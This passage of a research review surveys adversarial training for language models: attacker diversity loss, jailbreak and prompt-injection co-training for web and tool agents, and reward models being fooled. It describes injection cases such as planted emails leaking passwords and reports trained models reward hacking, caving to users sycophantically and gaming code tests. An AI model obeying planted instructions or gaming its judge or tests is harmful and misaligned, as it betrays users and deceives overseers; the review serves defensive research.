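This happened in the co-trained run. The most common pattern earned above-average rewards at first, and later the alternatives earned below-average rewards. By the last four iterations, at least 83% of the attacks in training began with the same four words.

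Two other observations fit this account. In Tava's three earlier runs, successful attacks were closer together than attacks in general at all 72 updates. In the new runs, attacks that resembled an earlier success worked 13 to 14 percentage points more often than others during the first half of training, whether or not the defender was learning. Tava also ruled out the sampling of training examples as a cause and found that unusually large updates were not the main cause.

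However, Tava did not change the reward, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. Each version also ran only once, and the ADR of the co-trained and frozen-defender runs already differed by 0.16 after the first two iterations, when their settings were identical. The delay is better supported, because all four ordinary co-training runs across both studies had kept at least 0.70 of their spread at iteration 12, compared with 0.496 with a frozen defender.

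Detecting the loss of diversity also depends on the measure. Attacks on the same request shared very few three-word sequences before training, and this hardly changed in any run. A measure that counts such overlaps, like the one in the Red Teaming Game, would have missed the loss.

### How far the findings agree

Liu and colleagues' result is compatible with Tava's because the two use different baselines. The 17.8% compares two trained attackers, so it does not measure how much variety the self-play attacker lost during training. An attacker can lose much of its variety and still be more diverse than another trained attacker. In Tava's data, the co-trained attacker had 80% more spread than the attacker trained against a frozen defender at iteration 12, but only 6% more at iteration 24.

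The studies also measure different kinds of diversity. Liu and colleagues plot attacks on 1,000 different requests, while ADR compares attacks on the same request. Tava's attackers became less diverse both across requests and within the same request. The average distance between attacks on different requests fell from 0.232 to 0.136 in the co-trained run and to 0.124 with a frozen defender.

The attackers' rewards also differ. Self-RedTeam's attacker can also win by making the defender refuse a harmless request, so a single attack is less likely to work in every case. AdvGRPO partly rewards its attacker for following the strategy in its instructions, which is unlikely to encourage new strategies.

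How thoroughly the defender learns probably matters most. In Tava's study, each defender update took only about 12 optimisation steps, and late in co-training 57–65% of attacks still succeeded against the current defender, so the attacker was under little pressure to change its attacks. Self-RedTeam trains the defender continually, and its defender stopped nearly all of the current attacker's attacks. No study has varied these factors one at a time, but together the results suggest that co-training slows the narrowing of attacks but doesn't stop it when the attacker is rewarded only for success and the defender learns slowly.

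### Changing the source of attacks

Variety in training is useful only if it makes the defender safer. In *CHASE* (2026), Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues ran the same defender training on two sources of attacks: an attacker trained by GRPO without examples of known attacks, and a collection of attacks generated by PAIR, an automated method.

They tested Llama-3.1-8B against five kinds of attack using the StrongREJECT score. A refusal scores 0, and other responses score up to 1 depending on how specific and convincing they are. The table averages the scores over two sets of harmful requests:

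| Attack in the test | Untrained | Trained on PAIR's attacks | Trained on CHASE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Fifth attack | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Training a defender on CHASE's attacks reduced the average score by 43.2%, compared with 28.6% for training on PAIR's. Both averages include PAIR, which the second defender had trained against. Without PAIR, the reductions are about 51% and 9%, so almost all of the protection from training on PAIR's attacks was against PAIR.

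This is good evidence that the source of attacks matters, but Markasserithodi and colleagues did not measure how diverse either source was. They also say their attacker converged on the kinds of framing that dominate known attacks. If so, the advantage may come more from resembling the test attacks than from variety, and a narrow attacker could do well by converging on the right strategies.

The comparison also provides little evidence about live opponents, because it uses only the first round, in which the attacker trained against the original model. Two further rounds of alternating training increased the reduction to 66.1% and then 76.0%. Over the three rounds, the share of attacks that avoided a refusal rose from 51% to 76%, but the answers became less useful for doing harm, with the attacker's average StrongREJECT score falling from 0.47 to 0.22.

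The first-round defender also became much less useful. It refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it complied with only 44% of XSTest's harmless questions, with rates ranging from 8% to 96% across question types. Its MT-Bench score fell from 7.42 to 5.50. The comparison between the two sources covers only the harmfulness of responses, so some of the broader protection could come from refusing more broadly.

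### Pushing the attacker elsewhere

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, set out to widen the attacks on purpose. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Train an attacker against the current defender and save the prompts that work.
2. Fine-tune the defender to refuse the prompts saved so far.
3. Reset the attacker to its starting weights, clear its training memory, and begin again.

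After five rounds, they pool the attacks from every round and use them to train the final defender. The reset keeps the new attacker from starting out favoring the same attacks as the old one, and pooling keeps the defender from learning only the latest attacks. The attackers use GFlowNet, which aims to sample prompts in proportion to a reward instead of always choosing the highest-reward one. GFlowNet on its own still tended to settle on a few easy targets.

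The main test swaps attackers and defenders. One column below gives the success rate of Active Attacks against defenders trained on ordinary GFlowNet attacks, and the other gives the reverse:

| Defender model | Active Attacks against GFlowNet-trained defender | GFlowNet against Active Attacks-trained defender |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.3% | 0.07% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 26.2% | 0.65% |
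| Mistral-7B | 31.3% | 0.26% |

Yun and colleagues report the first row as a relative gain of more than 400 times. The same calculation gives about 40 times for Gemma and no finite value for Llama, so the ratio mainly reflects how close the second number is to zero. The gap of 24 to 31 percentage points is more informative, although results varied widely between runs. Qwen's 31.3% has a standard deviation of 26 points over three runs.

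A fairer test uses attacks that neither group of defenders trained on. Against attackers trained with two other reinforcement learning methods, the GFlowNet-trained defenders let through an average of 6.6% and 16.4% of attacks, compared with 0% and 0.7% for defenders trained with Active Attacks. Active Attacks used the same number of reward queries and only about 6% more training time, so the improvement is unlikely to come from extra computation. It could come partly from stronger attacks, not only more varied ones.

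The paper also found that the distance between embeddings could be high even when most attacks were aimed at the same category of harm. Its alternative measure is the share of attack pairs that fall in different categories. This share rose over the first five rounds and then levelled off. The measure doesn't capture how requests are disguised, however, so a defender could cover every category and still be weak against an unfamiliar disguise.

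The defender may learn to refuse harmless requests, because its safety training pairs every attack prompt with a refusal, and at least one published example of an "attack" is an ordinary medical question. The trained Qwen model did about as well as before on six general tests of knowledge and reasoning, but those tests do not measure needless refusals.

### Widening the data without a game

A developer can also look for variety directly instead of relying on an attacker to discover it. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), split training into two tasks, finding the worst small change to each prompt and covering the range of prompts that people could write. They argue that earlier methods concentrated on the first and neglected the second, so models could resist elaborate attacks and still fail on simple rephrasings.

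Hu and colleagues' method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. Given a harmful response, the model generates prompts that could have led to it. They sampled 1,000 prompts for each harmful request and kept the 16 that worked best against the target model. They then trained the defender on these prompts while making worst-case changes to the defender's internal representation of each prompt. No second language model learns in response to the defender.

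The theoretical guarantee concerns average loss. If the loss on any example is at most $M$ in size, and the generated prompts differ from the true distribution by an average of at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$|R_{\text{true}} - R_{\text{generated}}| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

where each $R$ is the average worst-case loss over one of the distributions. With $M = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two averages differ by at most 0.2. Nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ without knowing the true distribution. An attacker also does not choose prompts at random from natural language, so a low average loss could hide a rare failure that a determined attacker would find. The equilibrium guarantee for the attack game covers that worst case, but only if training gets close to equilibrium.

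The main test measured the share of requests for which at least one of five attack methods succeeded. For Llama-3-8B, this was 36% after training with DAT and 77% after training with MixAT, the next best method. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 18% and 75%.

Nearly all of this lead comes from one attack, which generates prompts with the same diffusion technique that DAT uses for training. On Llama, that attack succeeded 32% of the time against DAT and 77% against MixAT. The other four attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time against DAT and 4% against MixAT. DAT therefore reduces a serious weakness in earlier defences, but it has not been shown to do better against unrelated attacks.

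Two further experiments provide the most direct evidence about variety. When Hu and colleagues trained the model on the 16 most effective of the 1,000 prompts for each request, instead of a single effective one, the diffusion attack's success rate fell from 54% to 22%. The model answered about 40% of harmless XSTest questions in both cases. But when they trained it on the 16 least effective prompts, the attack succeeded 61% of the time, more often than after training on one effective prompt.

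Wider data was also not enough on its own. When the model trained on the generated prompts without the worst-case changes to its internal representation, at least one attack method succeeded on 88% of requests. The figure was the same when it trained with those changes but without the generated prompts, and fell to 36% when it trained with both.

DAT makes models refuse many more harmless requests. After training, the Llama model answered 46% of XSTest's harmless questions, down from 66%, and Qwen's rate fell from 75% to 46%. Several of the other defences did about as badly. Hu and colleagues compared DAT with other forms of adversarial training but not with a co-trained defender, so it is unclear which approach gives more protection for the same loss of usefulness. A developer could combine the two approaches by using generated prompts as the starting requests for a live attacker.

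## Training tool-using agents against planted instructions

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, such as a web browser or an email program. Strangers write much of what it reads, and any of them can plant an instruction in a web page, email or tool output in the hope that the agent will obey it. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. For example, an agent summarising an inbox might read an email containing an instruction to send the user's password to someone else.

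Refusing the user's request is a poor defence against planted instructions, because the request is harmless and the page with the planted instruction usually also contains information the agent needs. The agent has to use that information without following the instruction.

The payoff is often easier to check than in conversation, because a program can test whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the planted instructions. Because the scores are more reliable, these experiments test more cleanly whether training gets close to equilibrium and whether the training opponents are representative of those the agent meets in deployment.

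Automatic checks still make mistakes. One benchmark counts an attack as successful if a certain word appears in the agent's output. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) inspected 1,024 outputs by hand in *SecPO* and found 67 that this rule had wrongly counted as successes, often because the word was part of a longer one.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent does very little. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a defender that other researchers had trained against jailbreaks in conversation. Only 2.4% of adaptive attacks succeeded against it, but it completed fewer than 8% of tasks when there was no attack.

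### How ARLAS trains an agent against past attackers

The most direct test of a population of attackers is ARLAS, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, built from two separate models. At each step of a web task, the attacker adds text to the page and the agent chooses an action, such as clicking a button. The agent's instructions contain made-up private details, and an attack succeeds if any of them appear in what the agent enters. The rewards come at the end:

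| Outcome | Agent | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Agent completes the task | +1 | −1 |
| Agent leaks private details | −1 | +1 |
| Agent fails or runs out of steps | −1 | −1 |

Wang, Li and colleagues call this game zero-sum, but the payoffs in the last row sum to −2. This probably helps in practice, because the attacker gains nothing by merely confusing the agent. The agent also loses as much by giving up as by leaking, so it has no reason to abandon a task. But the guarantees for zero-sum games do not apply directly.

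Training has three parts:

1. The base models rarely succeed in either role, which leaves reinforcement learning little to work with. Larger models therefore play 10,000 episodes first, and each smaller model learns to imitate the episodes that its own role won.
2. The agent then plays 16 episodes on each of 128 tasks. For every episode, the system picks an attacker at random from all the checkpoints so far. The attacker trains only against the latest agent, so that it looks for new weaknesses instead of reusing attacks that work only on old versions.
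3. GRPO then updates both models. The system drops tasks on which every episode ended the same way, since they give GRPO nothing to compare.

The agent's training resembles fictitious play. This is meant to prevent cycling, in which the agent forgets how to resist old attacks as it learns to resist new ones. But it also gives the agent less practice against the newest attacker, which supplies only about one opponent in 15 by the fifteenth iteration.

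The main experiment used Gemma 3 12B on BrowserGym, a collection of web tasks. On tasks neither model had trained on, the final attacker made the untrained agent leak in 55% of episodes and the final agent in 37%. Without an attack, the share of tasks the agent completed rose from 38% to 56%, although imitation alone had already raised it to 50%.

The attacker improved faster than the agent. When each agent faced the attacker from its own stage of training, the leak rate rose from 2% at the start to 37% at the end, so the game had not settled when training stopped. With Qwen3 14B, the final agent leaked to the final attacker 17% of the time, compared with 12% for the untrained agent.

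### What the past attackers contributed

Wang, Li and colleagues also trained a Gemma agent against only the latest attacker. The table compares leak rates for the two agents. The researchers adapted SPAG, an earlier method for training models in competitive language games, to web tasks.

| Attacker in the test | Agent trained on latest attacker only | ARLAS agent |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3% | 3% |
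| SPAG | 6% | 6% |
| From the latest-only run | 10% | 6% |
| ARLAS | 41% | 34% |
| Average | 15% | 12% |

The two agents tie against the first two attackers, which came from neither training run. ARLAS leads by seven points against the final attacker from its own run, the kind of opponent it had trained against. Its smaller lead against the other run's attacker is better evidence in its favor, because the other agent had trained against that kind of opponent.

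The two runs differed most in their attackers. Against the untrained agent, the attacker from the latest-only run succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 55% for the ARLAS attacker and 16% for an attacker trained only by imitation. Training against just the latest opponent therefore seems to have made the attacker worse, as one would expect if the players were cycling. But the ARLAS agent also practised against much stronger attacks, so its extra safety may not come from retaining defences against old ones.

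AgentDojo tests agents on office, travel and banking tasks with attacks that its designers wrote. The untrained Gemma agent failed against 6.3% of the attacks, the agent trained against only the latest attacker failed against 6.6%, and the ARLAS agent failed against 5.4%. SPAG also had a 5.4% failure rate without using a population, so training against past attackers was not necessary for this small gain.

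Wang, Li and colleagues found that ARLAS's attacks became more diverse during training, but they measured diversity across the pooled attacks from every checkpoint so far. That measure can rise even if each new attacker settles on fewer strategies, as other trained attackers have done.

### Past opponents on both sides

CoER saves past versions of the attacker and the agent, and trains each side against a mixture of current and past opponents. The attacker can plant text several times during a task and revise it after seeing how the agent responds. The agent gets a reward of 1 for completing the task safely, −0.2 for failing safely and −1 for carrying out the planted instruction. Unlike in ARLAS, giving up can therefore be the better choice. If the agent would complete the task unless the attack fooled it, stopping gives a higher expected reward when the chance of being fooled is above 60%.

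Zhang, Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B in stages, which gives a fairly clean breakdown of what helped:

| Training | Attack success | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Fixed attack templates | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Co-training, latest opponents only | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Co-training, past opponents included | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, followed by demonstrations | 0.2% | 76.2% |

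Training against a learning attacker lowered attack success by 2.9 points, and adding past opponents lowered it by another 2.4. Repeated evaluations of the same model varied by up to about one point, and no training run was repeated. In a separate single evaluation, training only the defender against past opponents, as ARLAS does, raised safe completion by 0.4 points, while training both sides against them raised it by 2.4.

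Most of the improvement comes from the last stage. Two larger models carried out tasks while the saved attackers tried to mislead them, and the agent learned to imitate the runs that were both safe and successful. When Zhang, Xiao and colleagues gave the untrained agent demonstrations recorded under fixed attacks, attacks on it succeeded 15.0% of the time, compared with 6.0% when the demonstrations were recorded under the trained attackers. For the co-trained agent, the rates were 9.0% and 0.25%. The trained attackers were thus at least as useful for collecting demonstrations as they had been as opponents.

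Zhang, Xiao and colleagues then froze the final agent and trained an attacker further against it, as a rough search for a best response. The attacker's success rate never exceeded 0.6%. But on AgentLAB, a benchmark where OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote adaptive attacks, the agent failed 14.1% of the time, down only slightly from 15.8% before the demonstrations. The tasks were different, but the result suggests that one trained attacker's failure is weak evidence that the agent is near equilibrium. CoER's attacker and agent also started from the same base model, and the researchers acknowledge that other kinds of attacker might find weaknesses that theirs missed.

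### A learning attacker compared with a frozen one

In *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker writes the whole task, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and what the tools return. A language model judges the result, so this system lacks the advantage of checking results with a program. The agent gains or loses one point for safety and one for completing the legitimate part of the task, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's average reward. The agent does not train against past attackers.

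All the agents started from Qwen3-8B. The comparison run used an attacker that kept writing new tasks but was not trained. Agent-SafetyBench and MSB are external safety benchmarks, and ALFWorld tests planning without attacks.

| Training | Agent-SafetyBench attack success | MSB attack success | ALFWorld accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 60.4% | 30.3% |
| Frozen attacker | 31.0% | 38.6% | 30.9% |
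| Learning attacker | 22.9% | 32.9% | 36.7% |
| Learning attacker, weighted tasks | 17.8% | 31.3% | 43.7% |

Letting the attacker learn during training lowered attack success by 8 points on one benchmark and 6 on the other. The agent also became better at planning, so greater caution does not explain the gain. These results support using a learning attacker more strongly than the conversation experiments did. The last row adds a weighting that favours tasks on which the agent's attempts get different rewards, because the agent learns nothing from a task under GRPO when all the attempts get the same reward.

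On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 6.7% of the time against the agent trained with the frozen attacker and 6.2% of the time against the agent from the full system, so the benefit varies a great deal between tests. The final attacker still beat the final agent 50% of the time, down from 93% against the untrained agent.

*AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) trains a small agent, Qwen3.5-4B, in a simulated web, where one language model predicts the page that follows each action and another judges whether the agent completed the task. The first stage has no attacks, and a third model writes new tasks, aiming for ones the agent completes about half the time. In the second stage, an attacker earns a reward only when its planted text turns a successful run into a failure, so it gets no credit for mistakes the agent would have made anyway. The agent trains on both new attacks and stored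 ones from earlier rounds.

The share of tasks the agent completed against the attackers from training rose from 48.1% to 57.5%. It had already reached 54.3% after the first stage, before the agent had seen any attack. But a run that skipped the first stage ended at 57.0%, so the gain can't be attributed to either stage alone.

Only agents from the first stage were tested in a real browser, on pages without attacks. They completed 44.4% of tasks, compared with 25.6% for the untrained agent, so the gain in ordinary competence clearly carried over to real web pages. The simulation was more lenient than the browser. On 52% of its attempts, the untrained agent succeeded in the simulation but failed in the browser. Evidence for the gain in robustness comes only from the simulation, where planted text could also make a task impossible without anyone noticing.

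### Better attacks without co-training

Attackers who adapt to a published defence often get past it. Chen and colleagues give the example of Meta-SecAlign, which trains models on simple, fixed attacks using the DPO loss. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained this way, only 1.8% of a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded, but 85% to 95% of adaptive ones did.

They blame both the weak attacks and the reference policy. DPO keeps the trained model close to the original model's behaviour on the same input, and the original model tends to obey planted instructions. Their loss, SecPO, compares the trained model's response to the attacked input $x_{\text{inj}}$ with the original model's response to the clean version $x_{\text{clean}}$:

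$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x_{\text{clean}})} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x_{\text{clean}})}\right]\right)$$

Here $y_w$ does the user's task and $y_l$ follows the planted instruction. In the earlier example, the reference policy followed the planted instruction 99% of the time, and the best policy under the ordinary penalty followed it about 0.4% of the time. Suppose the original model, given the clean page, would produce the response that follows the instruction only once in 10,000 tries. With the same $\beta$ and reward, the best policy under the new penalty follows the planted instruction less than once in 100 million tries.

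To get stronger attacks, Chen and colleagues use PAIR, which makes up to 240 attempts per training example against the current version of the agent. The attacker therefore adapts to the agent, but its weights never change. The tests used three other methods: TAP, a genetic search, and PISmith, which trains a new attacker against each finished defence. TAP and the genetic search had 800 tries per case, and PISmith had ten.

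| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Genetic search | TAP | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| With stronger attacks | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| With stronger attacks and the SecPO loss | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |

Average scores on six tests of ordinary ability hardly changed. Chen and colleagues then reused the stored attacks to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, with no live attacker. Genetic search succeeded 13.3% of the time against this model, compared with 93.7% against a Meta-SecAlign version. It succeeded 60.9% of the time against a version trained on the stored attacks with the ordinary DPO loss, so most of the improvement against genetic search came from changing the loss. Against TAP and PISmith, most of the improvement came from the stronger attacks.

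However, strong attacks are not always good training material. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained attackers against a frozen agent, collected the attacks that worked, and trained a defender on each collection. The last two columns give the highest success rate that any of three unfamiliar attacks achieved against each defender. All the defenders are based on Qwen3-4B.

| Source of attacks | Training tasks on which an attack succeeded | Defender trained by reinforcement learning | Defender trained on examples |
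|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| PISmith | 68.8% | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| PIPETTE | 70.5% | 20.0% | 2.5% |

PISmith broke twice as many training tasks as RL-Hammer, but the defender trained against it by reinforcement learning was considerably weaker. He et al. attribute this to both attackers rewording a few strategies. PIPETTE therefore rewards diversity of strategy directly. It keeps a list of the strategies it has found, and a language model grades how fully they explain each new attack, from 0 to 1. A successful attack with grade $E$ earns an additional reward of $1 - E$, while a failed one earns nothing extra.

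These results are some of the best evidence that training against varied attacks produces safer defenders. They are not conclusive, because PIPETTE also collected more attacks than the other methods, and the test had only 40 pairs of user tasks and planted tasks, so each pair accounts for 2.5 points of the score.

### Results against independent attackers

All six systems have at least one test with attacks from outside their own training. The table shows one for each.

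| System | Attacks used in training | Independent test | Attack success, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARLAS | All attacker checkpoints | Fixed attacks on AgentDojo | 6.3% → 5.4% |
| AgentSafeEvo | Latest attacker | Fixed attacks on AgentDojo | 22.2% → 6.2% |
| CoER | Current and past attackers | GPT-5.4 on AgentLAB | 37.4% → 14.1% |
| AdvSim2Real | Latest attacker and stored attacks | Kimi-K3 in the simulated web | Not measured (tasks completed: 23.0% → 30.7%) |
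| SecPO | Stored results of PAIR searches | Genetic search on AgentDojo, 800 tries | 81.3% → 8.8% |
| PIPETTE | One attacker, trained in advance | Genetic search on AgentDojo, 248 tries | 70.0% → 5.0% |

The tests of ARLAS and AgentSafeEvo are independent but not adaptive, so they provide little evidence of how well the trained agents would resist a determined attacker. In AdvSim2Real, Kimi-K3, a large model not used in training, reduced task completion far more than the trained attackers did, even though it could plant text only once per task.

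SecPO and PIPETTE achieve the largest reductions in attack success against independent adaptive attackers, and neither trains an attacker alongside the agent. This shows that an agent can become much more robust without co-training. It does not show that co-training is inferior, because both results are for Qwen3.6-27B, a bigger model than the other four systems used, and nobody has run all six under the same conditions. SecPO's remaining attack success rate is higher than PIPETTE's, but its test used a stronger attacker and allowed more tries, so SecPO is not necessarily the weaker defence.

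### Automated attackers at the laboratories

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the agent in the company's Atlas browser. The attacker tries an attack in a simulator, reads a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the attack before submitting it. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent sent the user's resignation instead. OpenAI retrained the agent on such attacks and released the new version to all Atlas users. The company gives no success rates and says prompt injection will probably never be fully "solved".

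GPT-Red, OpenAI's later attacker, reverses ARLAS's setup by training one attacker against a population of defenders. Wallace and colleagues want it to learn to probe each model for weaknesses rather than rely on one model's quirks. In a copy of an earlier red-teaming contest, GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. After GPT-Red had finished training, OpenAI used it to write attacks for training GPT-5.6, which was released to users.

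GPT-5.6 Sol fails against 0.05% of direct injections from GPT-Red, the attacker used in training, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026). Direct injections arrive in the user's own message, not in planted text. At that average rate per attempt, a thousand independent attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success. One family of direct attacks that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 still succeeds in up to 10% of attempts. For planted text, OpenAI reports more than 97% accuracy on several benchmarks of browsing and developer tools. It also reports no loss of general ability and no increase in needless refusals.

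Independent tests of deployed models gave less favourable results. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had trained with earlier versions of its automated attacker, carried out the planted instruction 20.8% of the time on a benchmark of 1,838 realistic agent tasks with fixed attacks. They also found that Anthropic's Opus 5.0 completed only 70.0% of ordinary tasks on another benchmark, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5, partly because it refused harmless requests. Google researchers led the work on ARLAS but tested it only on openly available models, so its results don't show how often Google's deployed agents fail.

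## Whether winning the game means having better values

A program can check whether an agent leaked a password, but not whether people would endorse an answer after thinking it over, so most alignment games leave the second question to a judge. The first premise of the argument for these games is that the judge's verdict represents what people want.

### Four things that can come apart

A claim that training improved a model's values could refer to any of four things:

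| | What it is | How experiments measure it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's verdict | The payoff the model learns from | In every game, by definition |
| A benchmark score | The result of a fixed test, often scored by a different judge | In nearly every experiment |
| People's considered preference | What people would choose with enough time and the relevant facts | Hardly ever; quick choices by human raters come closest |
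| The model's dispositions | What the model tends to do, including in situations unlike training | In part, by testing unfamiliar situations |

MNPO trained a model using the reward model ArmoRM, and GPT-5-mini then scored the model's answers. A good score from a second judge is evidence that the model didn't just exploit quirks of the first. But the two judges may share a bias, such as one toward long or flattering answers.

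Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained Llama-3.1-8B by ordinary RLHF with a reward model fitted to preference comparisons. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to those of the same model before RLHF 62% of the time. But when a user disagreed with a correct answer, the trained model abandoned it 68% of the time, up from 34% before RLHF. Two of the four measures improved, while this form of sycophancy, which most people would dislike on reflection, got worse.

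Few studies in this literature use human raters. The closest test is in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which trained Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches that customers simulated by a language model preferred. When people compared the trained model's pitches with the original model's, they chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The simulated customers had chosen them 55.9% of the time, so in this case the simulation predicted people's choices very well.

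But the raters said which product they would be more likely to buy. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. A customer might buy the case because of that pitch and regret it when it arrived. Human ratings of this kind are better evidence than ratings from another model, but they still don't measure what people would prefer on reflection.

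### Changing the judge

AdvGame's judge compares two responses side by side. Paulus and colleagues also tried a judge that scores each response separately, with the higher score winning. The training curves looked better for both players. The trained defender did worse in tests where GPT-4o judged safety:

| Judge in training | HarmBench attack success | WildJailbreak attack success | DAN attack success | Arena-Hard |
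|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares two responses | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| Scores each response separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |

Paulus and colleagues see this as evidence that models can exploit separate scores more easily. The curves are weak evidence because a different judge produced each one, as they acknowledge. The test results are stronger evidence that the choice of judge matters, but a simpler explanation is that the model learned less without exploiting anything, because a judge that gives both a good and a mediocre response 8 out of 10 provides no useful comparison. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could have an independent judge score the defender throughout training. If the defender were exploiting the training judge, its independent score would fall while its training score kept rising.

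The GRPO version of AdvGame also learns from separate scores and did about as badly on HarmBench, so scoring responses separately instead of comparing them may explain much of the gap between it and the main version on this test. Paulus and colleagues suggest that a better-designed reward might solve part of the problem, and they do not claim that comparing responses always works better.

Liu and colleagues argue that Self-RedTeam's gains are not specific to WildGuard, the classifier that supplied its rewards. They retrained Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3Guard, a classifier from another model family. This version did better than the WildGuard-trained one on eight of 11 measures, tied on one, and did slightly worse on two, both of which test willingness to answer harmless requests. They also note that other judges scored the adaptive attacks, and that benchmarks such as DAN have their own labels.

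The point about labels is less convincing. A label can show that a request is harmful, but something still has to decide whether the model's response was safe. DAN is also the one test of four on which the gain vanished when Paulus and colleagues retested the released model with GPT-4o:

| Test | Fall in attack success, Liu and colleagues | Fall in attack success, Paulus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
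| HarmBench | 42% | 47% |
| WildJailbreak | 43% | 41% |
| WildGuardTest | 41% | 43% |
| DAN | 43% | 0% |

These are relative reductions for Qwen2.5-7B. On three of the tests, the reductions measured with WildGuard and GPT-4o are almost identical, which is good evidence that the defender did not merely learn to fool WildGuard. The agreement would be weaker evidence if both models missed the same harmful responses, and only careful human review could rule that out.

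### Training an opponent to fool the judge

Judge errors can themselves be the target of a game. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to write bad answers that a reward model scores highly. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model to recognise bad answers. If $R_1$ is the score from the target and $R_2$ the score from the second model, the attacking policy earns

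$$R_1 - \lambda R_2$$

provided that $R_1$ is above the average for ordinary answers to that prompt. With $\lambda = 2$, an answer that scores 1 from the target and −2 from the second model earns 5. A good answer that scores 2 from both earns −2.

The attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters. The models gave high scores to answers that had no punctuation or had random text in the middle. Bukharin and colleagues then paired about 1,000 of the bad answers with ordinary ones, marked the ordinary ones as better, and retrained the reward model. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. RLHF could then run for three times as many steps before the policy began exploiting the reward model.

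A judge that resists one kind of attack may still be vulnerable to another. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested reward models and search-ranking models against several kinds of manipulation. Training against altered words often gave little protection against inserted sentences, and the reverse was also common. Combining the methods worked best overall. For a reward model, it cut the success rate of simple edits from 93% to 63%. It cut the success rate of word swaps suggested by a language model only from 99% to 97%, though the swaps then needed an average of 83 edits to succeed instead of 49. These rates are high partly because the attacker had up to 512 rounds of edits.

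Tamber and colleagues then used the reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the policy from the most strongly trained reward model beat the policy from an ordinary one in 46.5% of comparisons and lost in 42.5%, with the rest ties. With a stronger KL penalty, it won 45.8% and lost 38.9%. Yet the strongly trained reward model had fitted held-out comparisons slightly worse than the ordinary one. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers therefore doesn't fully predict how well it will train a policy that can learn to exploit its mistakes.

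Adv-RM finds errors through disagreement between reward models, so it can miss errors the models share. If the people who labelled the data tended to favor flattery, every reward model trained on those labels may give it high scores. Beigi and colleagues address this with adversarial reward auditing (ARA), in which a "Hacker" policy seeks high scores from one reward model and an "Auditor" checks that model's internal activations for signs of cheating.

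For each prompt, the Auditor's training data include an answer that the labeller preferred and one that the labeller rejected. The difference between their activations gives a direction that roughly represents "better". A Hacker answer is suspicious if it outscores the preferred answer without moving in that direction:

$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

$C$ measures how well the answer's movement matches the preferred direction, where 1 is a perfect match. $G$ is the answer's lead over the preferred answer, divided by the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one. If $G = 2$, an answer with $C = 0.9$ has a suspicion score of 0.2, while one with $C = 0.1$ scores 1.8.

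The Auditor learns to separate suspicious answers from preferred ones, and the Hacker loses reward when the Auditor catches it. The Auditor also trains on old Hacker answers that it still fails to catch, which Beigi and colleagues compare to fictitious play. During the ordinary RLHF that follows, the system multiplies each reward by a power of the Auditor's estimated probability that the answer is genuine. This penalizes suspicious answers only when the reward is positive, because shrinking a negative reward raises it.

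The results for Llama-3.1-8B include code gaming, in which the model cheats on tests instead of solving a programming problem:

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Code problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| RLHF with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
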